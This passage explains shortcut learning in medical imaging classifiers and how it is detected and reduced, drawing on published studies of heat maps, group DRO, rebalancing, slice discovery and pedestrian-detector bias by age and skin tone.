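Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing, changes how strongly a network encodes an attribute, such as age, without changing the images. They give the network two final layers, one for the disease and one for age, and train them together. A multiplier controls how the age layer affects the layers that the two share. A positive value makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative value removes information about age.

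The researchers trained 125 networks on each dataset, five for each of 25 multipliers. For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could recover age and how much the disease classifier's error rates varied with age. If the error rates vary more with age in networks that encode age more strongly, the researchers conclude that the networks use age as a shortcut.

For fluid around the lungs, researchers compared the original dataset with a biased version and a balanced one. To make the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without fluid and younger patients with it, until the patients with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without. For the balanced version, they removed the age differences. The rank correlation between how strongly a model encoded age and how unequal its error rates were was 0.67 in the biased data and 0.22 in the original data.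 In the balanced data it was −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also supports Glocker and colleagues' point about encoding. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose probes predicted age with similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

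The researchers also found a race-based shortcut in networks that detect an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the 125 networks had more equal error rates than the original and were at least as accurate.

Brown and colleagues got a different result for acne. A skin classifier encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, but the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the correlation is nearly as large as the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they accept as evidence of one in the original X-ray data.

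Shortcut testing requires a recorded attribute, such as age, and retraining the network many times, so it assesses a training procedure more than a finished product. It would also miss a shortcut that harmed all age groups equally, because it measures differences in their error rates.

### Heat maps

Heat maps, or saliency maps, work on a trained model and can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray. But the person reading the map has to notice the cue and recognise that it is irrelevant.

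It is difficult to detect a shortcut from a heat map if the cue is invisible or affects the whole image. A model that relies on contrast may produce a map that highlights the lungs, which would reassure a radiologist. Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions highlighted by their heat maps and tested race recognition again. The AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the networks could also use information outside those regions. Nor did the maps show which features within the highlighted regions revealed a patient's race.

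In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) object that most researchers inspect heat maps one image at a time, without a statistical test. Their method, OSCAR, compares the heat maps of three networks. The first is the disease classifier under test, and the second predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The third detects the same disease as the first but was trained on data in which the disease was about equally common in both sexes.

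OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their average influence and combines the ranks across the test set. If the classifier under test relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex network's more closely than the balanced network's ranking does. Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that its measures responded to how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the label. When they reduced the influence of the flagged regions, the classifier's performance gaps between groups shrank.

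OSCAR can therefore detect reliance on cues that people cannot see, but it needs a suspected attribute and labels for it. Similar rankings are also only indirect evidence, because two networks may use the same region for different reasons. For example, the heart may reveal both a patient's sex and a disease. The method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse photographs is more suitable for unsuspected cues. They grouped similar heat maps, so a recurring pattern stood out before anyone had named the cue.

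### What external validation can rule out

Some developers treat a good result in external validation as proof that their model has not learned a shortcut. Their argument has three premises:

1. A shortcut relies on an association that does not hold in the external data.
2. Where the association does not hold, a model that relies on it scores lower.
3. The model does not score lower on the external data.

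If all three premises are true, the model has not learned a shortcut. The main objection is to premise 1, because the external data may contain the same cue. At a second hospital that uses the scanner mark in the same way, the ideal learner in the worked example would again be 90% accurate and pass the test. Gichoya and colleagues' networks also recognised race in external data, so a classifier could use race and still pass if race and disease were associated in the same way in the training and external data.

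Premise 2 can fail if the external data are easier to classify for some other reason. If the patients at the new hospital have more advanced disease, the clearer signs of it in their images may raise the score by as much as the missing shortcut lowers it. Premise 3 requires enough external cases to detect a fall in the score.

External validation is better at exposing shortcuts than at ruling them out. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx model had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set but 0.57 to 0.61 on three external collections. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same external collections. Its scores were stable, so it probably doesn't rely heavily on a cue specific to the Henry Ford images, but it could still use one that accompanies COVID-19 in all four collections. Developers can make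 the test stronger by first measuring how well suspected cues predict the diagnosis in the external data, then choosing hospitals where the association is absent or reversed.

Many developers have no external data at all. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to predict the external score without them. They randomly rearrange the pixels in every image, which destroys all shapes but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. They then train a new model on the shuffled images. If it does better than chance, they attribute the excess to differences in how hospitals acquire images, and subtract it from the original score:

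predicted external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

They tested this on 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and medical notes, shuffling the sounds, recordings and text in a similar way. Some of the results were:

| Training data → external data | Internal AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Predicted external AUROC | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
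| CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public → hospital's own | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung disease on CT, diagnostic → planning scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings, PTB-XL → LUDB | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUROC was 0.20 higher than the external one. Ong Ly and colleagues describe this as a 20% overestimate of accuracy, but a 0.20 difference in AUROC does not mean that the models misclassified 20% more cases. The predicted external AUROC was 0.04 too low on average. In 8 of 11 comparisons it was closer to the actual external AUROC than the internal AUROC was, but for the heart recordings it was 0.18 too low.

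The researchers attribute the gap to shortcut learning, although differences in patients and labels probably contributed too. Performance fell by only 0.02 from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, whereas Rafferty and Rajan's ResNet50 lost far more between the same two collections. The size of the fall therefore depends on more than the collections. The two studies used different networks and may have tested different findings.

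The formula assumes that everything a model can learn from shuffled images is a shortcut and that the original model used all of it. The first assumption has some support, because models trained on shuffled data scored only 0.52 on average on shuffled external data. But disease can also change the mix of light and dark that remains after shuffling, for instance when fluid makes part of a lung look white. The method can also err in the other direction, and its prediction could be much too high for a model that relies on text, markers or chest drains, because shuffling destroys these along with the anatomy.

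## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

Developers who find a shortcut can try to collect better data, but Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that this can be too expensive, or practically impossible when a condition is rare. Developers can instead change how a model learns from the images they already have, by altering the mix of training images, the quantity that training minimises, the weights of the last layer, or the features that the network extracts.

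### Rebalancing the data

Rebalancing makes the cue equally common in every category, so it no longer helps predict the label. In the earlier example, the 1,000 training images fall into four groups: 450 diseased images with the scanner mark, 50 diseased images without it, 50 healthy images with it and 450 healthy images without it. Developers can discard images until each group has 50, which wastes 800 images, or repeat images from the two smaller groups until each group has 450.

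Either way, half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones carry the mark. An ideal learner then gives the mark a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and keeps the lesion's weight at 1.39. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at the training hospitals but rises from 50% to 80% at the hospital where the mark is random. A developer who compared the two classifiers on an ordinary test set, drawn from the training hospitals, would therefore choose the one that relies on the mark.

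Real networks may gain less from repetition than an ideal learner does. Showing each rare image nine times as often adds no new images, and a large network can memorise the repeated ones.

### Minimising the loss in the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rule that fails only in a small group costs little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the goal as

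min over θ of ( max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y)] ), with (x, y) drawn from group g

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label and E the expected value. In practice, the average loss over a group's training images replaces the expected loss.

The algorithm gives every group a weight q, and these weights add up to 1. One training step works as follows:

1. Take an image from one of the groups and compute its loss.
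2. Multiply that group's q by exp(step size × loss), then rescale all the q's so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Shift the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's q.

Suppose each of the four groups has a q of 0.25, the step size is 0.1 and a diseased image without the mark has a loss of 2. The q for that image's group rises to 0.29, and the others fall to 0.24. A group with persistently high losses therefore gains more and more influence on the network.

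Reducing the model's expected loss in its worst group also limits its expected loss at a new hospital that has the same four kinds of image in different proportions. The loss there is an average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. This limit does not hold if the new hospital's scanners change how the images within a group look.

Sagawa and colleagues found that the new objective often achieves little by itself. They tested it on Waterbirds, which they had created for this purpose, and on the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on test images, meaning the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

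| Training | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard penalty on large weights | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, the networks classified practically every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, so even the highest group loss was close to zero and group DRO had nothing left to reduce. A penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong prevented the networks from fitting every image. Accuracy on the rare group then fell under ordinary training, but group DRO prevented most of that drop. Average accuracy on the blond-hair task was 93.5% with group DRO and the stronger penalty, slightly below the 94.8% for ordinary training with the standard penalty.

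Rebalancing also provides much of this benefit. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, rebalancing by sampling equally from every group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0% with rebalancing and 91.4% with group DRO, and on the blond-hair task it was 83.3% and 88.9%. The difference was larger on a sentence-pair task, where rebalancing reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, and group DRO reached 77.7%.

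### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a correction that takes less computation. Developers train a network as usual, then retrain only its last layer on a small set with the same number of images from each group. The method assumes that the earlier layers already extract the signs of disease and that the last layer just gives the cue too much weight.

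The formula in the worked example, 2.20 × mark + 1.39 × lesion, works like a last layer with two features. Retraining that layer on balanced images would change the weights to 0 and 1.39. But if gradient starvation has kept the earlier layers from learning to detect the lesion, the new last layer has no lesion feature to use instead of the mark.

The balanced images should be new to the network. According to Delzer and Bender, the method's developers used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set and got results similar to group DRO's.

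### Separating the features

Disentanglement aims to keep information about the confounder out of the features that determine the diagnosis. In the version that Müller and Berens tested, the network reduces each image to four numbers. Two of them determine the disease output, and the other two determine an output for the confounder, such as the patient's sex. Training minimises

classification loss + λ × dependence between the two pairs of numbers

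where λ sets the strength of the second term. One measure of dependence, distance correlation, checks whether images that are far apart in the disease numbers also tend to be far apart in the confounder numbers. Another is mutual information, the amount that one pair reveals about the other, which a separate network estimates during training.

A third measure, maximum mean discrepancy, did poorly. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that their formula only pushes the two pairs towards the same distribution, so two identical pairs would satisfy it perfectly even though each fully determines the other.

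Adversarial training has the same aim but does not divide the features. A second classifier learns to predict the confounder from the features, while the network learns both to diagnose the disease and to make those predictions inaccurate.

### What developers must know about the cue

Developers must name the cue in advance to use any of these methods. Rebalancing, group DRO and disentanglement, as described here, require a record of the cue for every training image, while last-layer retraining requires one only for the small balanced set. Developers also need the cue recorded for their validation images to choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

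Repeating images from a rare group or giving them more weight cannot work if the group is empty, even when the cue is known. In the COVID-19 collections where every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, there were no positive images from the second source to repeat or give more weight.

Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to a second shortcut once training suppresses the first, as happened when the Dartmouth researchers tried to stop networks from predicting diet from knee X-rays. After the correction, developers should therefore test again for reliance on other cues as well as the one they targeted.

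### A comparison under strong confounding

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing and disentanglement on three tasks. The networks had to separate low handwritten digits from high ones, with the thickness of the strokes as the confounder; detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the confounder; and detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial filter imitating scanner noise. In training, the confounder agreed with the label in 95% of images. In the hardest test it agreed in only 5%, with these AUROCs:

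| Method | Digits | Fluid around the lungs | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with disentanglement. But on the chest X-rays, the combination scored only 0.01 higher than rebalancing alone, while the scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between repetitions. The evidence for the combination comes mainly from the eye scans, where the confounder was artificial.

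Distance correlation probably needed rebalancing to remove a conflict between the two parts of its training goal. If sex and disease agree in 95% of the images, features that accurately indicate the disease also reveal the patient's sex, so the network can't make the two pairs of numbers independent without losing accuracy. Mutual information did well without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 2 for rebalancing alone.

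The benefit also depended on how strong the confounding was. For the digits, no method helped much until the agreement in training exceeded 85%, but at 98% the best methods raised the AUROC by roughly 0.25 to 0.30. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The comparison may overstate the benefit for ordinary disease classifiers, because even the uncorrected networks learned to predict the confounder as a second task. This could have made the confounder easier to use as a shortcut.

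Rebalancing alone did not remove the confounder, the patient's sex, from the disease features. A simple classifier could still identify sex from these features with 67% accuracy, and adding distance correlation lowered this to 54%. The nearly equal AUROCs also suggest that a network can encode a cue without relying on it much.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods where data were scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with the cue so closely tied to the label that each rare group had only 8 training and 2 validation images. They used average group accuracy, which counts every group equally.

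Three other methods, tested alongside last-layer retraining and group DRO, use explanations of the model's decisions. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut cue. P-ClArC then removes differences along that direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to them. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the classifier changes its answer. If an expert judges that an altered image's true category has not changed, the image joins the training set with its original label, so the method rebalances the training set with new images.

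| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (two rare groups) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (one rare group) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
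| Smiling faces, opacity of a watermark (two rare groups) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine datasets, but unlike the other methods, it used a network trained on a balanced version of the data. Delzer and Bender used this network in place of a human expert, but a developer with 8 exceptions would not have the balanced data needed to train it. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD.

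Last-layer retraining, however, was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images for the balanced set, to give every method the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. The method did much better on the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly.

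The results also depended on accurate records of the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to replace these records with the heat-map grouping that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse photographs. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, accuracy on the follicles fell from 82.7% to 76.1% for last-layer retraining and from 79.2% to 73.5% for group DRO.

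A shortage of validation images is harder to work around. If a rare group has two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a developer choosing between versions of a model is largely guessing. Some methods did better with the less accurate labels on some datasets, and Delzer and Bender attribute this mostly to the shortage of validation images.

### What happens at other hospitals

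Both comparisons tested for a known cue in images from the same collections as the training data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues examined whether the benefits carry over to other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including resampling, group DRO and adversarial training. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

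The main measure was the fairness gap between two groups of patients. For a disease, this is the difference in the share of cases the model misses. For the label "no finding", it is the difference in the share of ill patients wrongly given that label. With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on new MIMIC-CXR images with a similar AUROC.

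Among models that predict "no finding", those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. A doctor who reads such a model's score as a probability would be misled more often about some groups than others.

Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUROC on other datasets, but their fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR were a less reliable guide to their gaps elsewhere. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR almost always had smaller gaps elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). In five combinations the correlation was negative, so the models that looked fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5.

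A change of hospital can create a gap in error rates by affecting one group of patients more than another. One model, trained in the ordinary way on CheXpert to predict "no finding", had almost no gap between the sexes on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A method that equalises error rates in the training data cannot correct for a difference that arises only in the new hospital.

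Choosing models whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller average gaps than choosing models with a small gap on MIMIC-CXR, across 42 combinations of external collection, diagnosis and attribute. Adversarial training, which removes such information, did best of the six methods. The p-values for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results, which makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Adversarial training also did much worse than rebalancing on Müller and Berens's chest X-rays. They measured AUROC after reversing a known association, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither shows that one method is best for every purpose.

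Using a large pretrained model does not avoid the problem either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists'.

In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to "thoroughly evaluate any external models on your own data" and to train their own models when they have enough images. The advice to evaluate external models applies equally when the developer has already corrected a shortcut, because the correction is evidence about only one cue in the developer's data. A hospital still has to measure the model's error rates on its own patients, separately for the groups that the shortcut could harm.

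## Which subgroups to test, including unlabelled ones

A classifier can have a good overall score and still fail badly in a small group. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a disease. The classifier detects 893 of the 940 with the common form (95%) and 36 of the 60 with a rare form (60%), so its overall sensitivity is 92.9%. If it missed every rare case, its sensitivity would still be 89.3%.

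The average can also mislead a developer choosing between two versions. If an update raised sensitivity to 96% for the common form and lowered it to 50% for the rare one, the overall figure would rise to 93.2%, even though the classifier would miss six more patients with the rare form. The update would be a poor choice if the rare form is more dangerous, as it often is.

### Kinds of subgroup

Developers can divide their test cases in several ways:

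| Subgroups defined by | Medical examples | Driving examples |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Age, sex, skin colour | Child, wheelchair user |
| Type of disease or object | Hairline fracture, early tumour | Person pushing a bicycle |
| Equipment | Portable X-ray machine, scanner model | Camera type, dirty lens |
| Scene or setting | Emergency department, intensive care | Night, fog, road without a crossing |

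A failure may also occur only where two of these attributes meet. In this invented example, each of the four groups has the same number of patients, and the figures are sensitivities:

| | Portable machine | Fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 95% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 75% | 95% |

Sensitivity is 85% in both age groups and 85% on both machines, so a developer who checked age and machine separately would find no difference. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, three scanners and five disease types make 120 groups, and 1,000 cases would give an average of about eight per group. Developers therefore have to decide which groups matter most.

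### Choosing groups before seeing the results

One way to choose subgroups is to ask which errors would do the most harm. A missed pneumothorax is most dangerous in an untreated patient, and a missed pedestrian is most dangerous when the car has little room to stop.

Developers can also start from suspected cues and test cases where the cue and the label disagree. If they suspect that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, they need images of patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, whom it may miss, and of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, whom it may wrongly flag. For a pedestrian detector that may rely on zebra crossings, they need images of pedestrians away from crossings and of empty crossings.

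Developers should fix the groups and their boundaries before they see any results. If they run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when no real differences exist. If they can move an age boundary from 60 to 65 afterwards, they may be able to make a gap appear or disappear. Planning ahead also helps them record the details they need for each image. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testing separately by medical features, demographics and scanning equipment, which is possible only if these are recorded for each image.

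### Hidden subgroups and the chest drain

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures do not always follow the attributes that hospitals record. A hidden subgroup has its own error rate but no recorded label to identify it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tried three ways of finding such groups.

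One way to choose subgroups is to have an expert list the subtypes of a disease and label the test images accordingly. Researchers did this for a hip-fracture classifier with an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. Sensitivity was only 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. Neck fractures made up 13% of the 643 fractures but, based on the reported rates, about seven of the twelve that the classifier missed. But this method can't reveal a subtype the expert didn't think of.

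The second way is to look for a pattern in the classifier's errors. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test images. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

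Part of this difference could arise without a shortcut, because small pneumothoraces are harder to see and often need no drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a shortcut, because its networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax. The paper also puts the share of NIH pneumothorax cases with drains at only 43% for women and 50% for men, so the 80% figure may not apply to the whole collection.

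The third way is to let an algorithm group the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a radiologist would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on X-rays of arms and hands. The network's performance on images with metal implants differed from its average, but implants were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

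### How slice discovery works

Researchers now call this third approach slice discovery, a slice being a set of cases with something in common. It usually has four steps:

1. **Embed the images.** Olesen and colleagues took each image's embedding from the classifier under test. Others use a separate network such as CLIP, which learned from photographs and their captions and may pick up features that the classifier ignores.
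2. **Cluster the images with their errors.** An algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and on which the classifier behaves similarly.
3. **Describe the clusters.** Researchers check which recorded attributes are unusually common in each cluster, and experts look at the images for features that nobody recorded.
4. **Confirm on fresh data.** Researchers assign new images to the same clusters and measure the error rates again.

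Domino, a widely used method, carries out the second step with a mixture model. In a simplified version of it, the fit between an image and a cluster is proportional to

cluster's share of all images × P(embedding | cluster) × P(classifier's output | cluster)^γ

A larger γ gives the classifier's output more influence. The clusters then differ more in accuracy, but beyond some point the images within each cluster have less in common. The original Domino also uses the true labels, so it can group errors directly. The simplified version leaves the labels out, so a hospital can assign new patients to clusters before anyone knows their diagnosis.

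The last step is necessary because a search for bad clusters will always find some. If 15 clusters of 100 images all had a true error rate of 10%, the worst would typically show about 15% by chance.

### Do the discovered groups hold up?

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues first tested the simplified method on groups they had planted (*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, MICCAI 2025). They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, mostly those showing disease, and trained a classifier on the images. Without any record of the marks, the method found clusters on which the classifier's accuracy matched its accuracy on the four real groups (neither mark, one, the other, or both). The marks were easy to see, so the test was not very demanding.

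They then looked for unknown groups in real images. On chest X-rays, the method found clusters where a classifier for an enlarged heart was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% on most clusters. On skin photographs, it found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions where the classifier was 5% accurate. The skin clusters followed the lesions' colour and size. Neither set of clusters corresponded closely to patients' sex, and the chest X-ray clusters did not follow age or ethnicity either.

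The same group later published a more detailed study of the chest X-rays. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, formed 15 clusters on about 22,000 validation images and measured them on about 22,000 test images. They compared each cluster with all the other images and corrected for the number of comparisons:

| Measure | Clusters that differed significantly | Range across clusters |
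|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11 of 15 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Specificity | 10 of 15 | 0.02–0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 7 of 15 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUROC | 1 of 15 | 0.67–0.89 |

Many of the clusters therefore held up on new images, although these came from the same collection, not another hospital. It is less clear whether they identify patients whom the classifier serves badly. An enlarged heart appeared in 8% of the images in one cluster and 61% in another. With the classifier's overall sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.94, that difference alone would produce accuracies of 0.90 and 0.65, a gap that covers most of the observed range.

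Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this way, but they are distorted here because the method clusters images partly by the classifier's output. The least accurate cluster consisted mainly of images classified as positive, and any such group will have a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, whoever the patients are. In the earlier screening example, the 1,080 people the classifier flagged would form a "subgroup" with 8.3% accuracy even if the classifier worked equally well for everybody. The skin cluster with 5% accuracy may well have arisen in the same way.

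Another cluster, described as "high BMI, males", had a sensitivity of 0.10. The researchers suggest that doctors assess such patients themselves. But sensitivity was 0.48 for all men in the study and 0.47 for all patients with a body mass index above 40, about the same as for everyone. The description may fit the cluster without explaining its errors. A direct test would be to measure sensitivity for all men with a high body mass index, whichever cluster they are in.

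Several other clusters had no clear description, and the descriptions changed when the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images. One cluster raised a specific suspicion because it contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the classifier with group DRO, using membership of this cluster as the group label, and balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

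Slice discovery can also miss groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If an embedding leaves out such a difference, clustering cannot find the failures that the difference causes. Bissoto and colleagues' clusters did separate front views from side views, so the objection applies mainly to subtler differences.

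### Pedestrian detection by age and skin tone

Researchers have mostly tested pedestrian detectors on groups that people can label by eye. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared the average precision of eight detectors on people with lighter and darker skin in American street scenes. When a detector's box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 75%, measured as IoU, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When an overlap of 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors seem to have found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people.

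Only 100 of the 487 people in the test had darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculate that confirming a gap of 5 percentage points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors had a gap in the same direction, but they were tested on the same 487 people, so the eight results are not independent.

The researchers also checked whether partly hidden pedestrians or time of day explained the gap. It remained when they removed people who were partly hidden, and in daylight. It reversed at night, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. The researchers had to leave out small figures because annotators could not agree on their skin tone, so the results apply only to pedestrians fairly close to the car. They also could not test the models and training data that carmakers use, a criticism Georgia Tech acknowledges in its account of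 the study.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a larger test with eight detectors and 8,311 images from four collections. They counted a pedestrian as missed if no box overlapped the labelled one by more than 50%. These are the average miss rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
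| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The result for children is the most convincing. All eight detectors missed them significantly more often than adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. One of the better detectors missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children. The night figure is less certain because the reported rates correspond to only 71 children.

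Li and colleagues found no significant skin-tone gap by day or night when they averaged over the detectors. Three of the eight detectors had a significant gap overall, but those three missed lighter-skinned people more often. The headline of one news item about the study, *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, therefore does not match the current version of the results. The results do not contradict those of Wilson and colleagues, who also found almost no gap when a 50% overlap was enough to count as a detection. The two studies are not fully independent, because Li and colleagues appear to have used the skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues collected for their training images.

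Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are smaller, and show that missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. Comparing children and adults whose boxes are the same height would test this more directly. Even if size explains the whole gap, the danger to children remains. A 1.10-metre child 30 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult 48 metres away. A detector that needs the same number of pixels for both would therefore detect the child when the car is 18 metres closer, which is 1.2 seconds later at 54 km/h.

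### Finding the cause of a gap

Developers who find a gap between subgroups still need to know its cause to choose a remedy. *ICON²* (2023) argues that object detection research has no consistent method for separating the effect of an attribute such as skin tone from the effects of the factors that accompany it.

If a performance gap between groups arises because one group's images are harder to classify, it should shrink when developers compare cases of similar difficulty, such as pedestrians of the same size in the same light. More training examples may help, but developers may also need a better camera or a second sensor.

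Label errors can create a false performance gap between subgroups or exaggerate a real one. In the collection of arm and hand X-rays, only 60% of the images showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those showing fractures. If 100 patients have the joint disease and a perfect classifier flags them all, a test with these labels would count 40 of them as false alarms. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.76 for this group and 0.91 overall, but label errors may explain some of that difference. Developers can check by having experts relabel a sample from each group.

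A difference in prevalence can also produce a gap in accuracy, as it did in the X-ray clusters. Comparing sensitivity and specificity avoids most of this problem, but sensitivity can still differ if one group's patients have more advanced disease.

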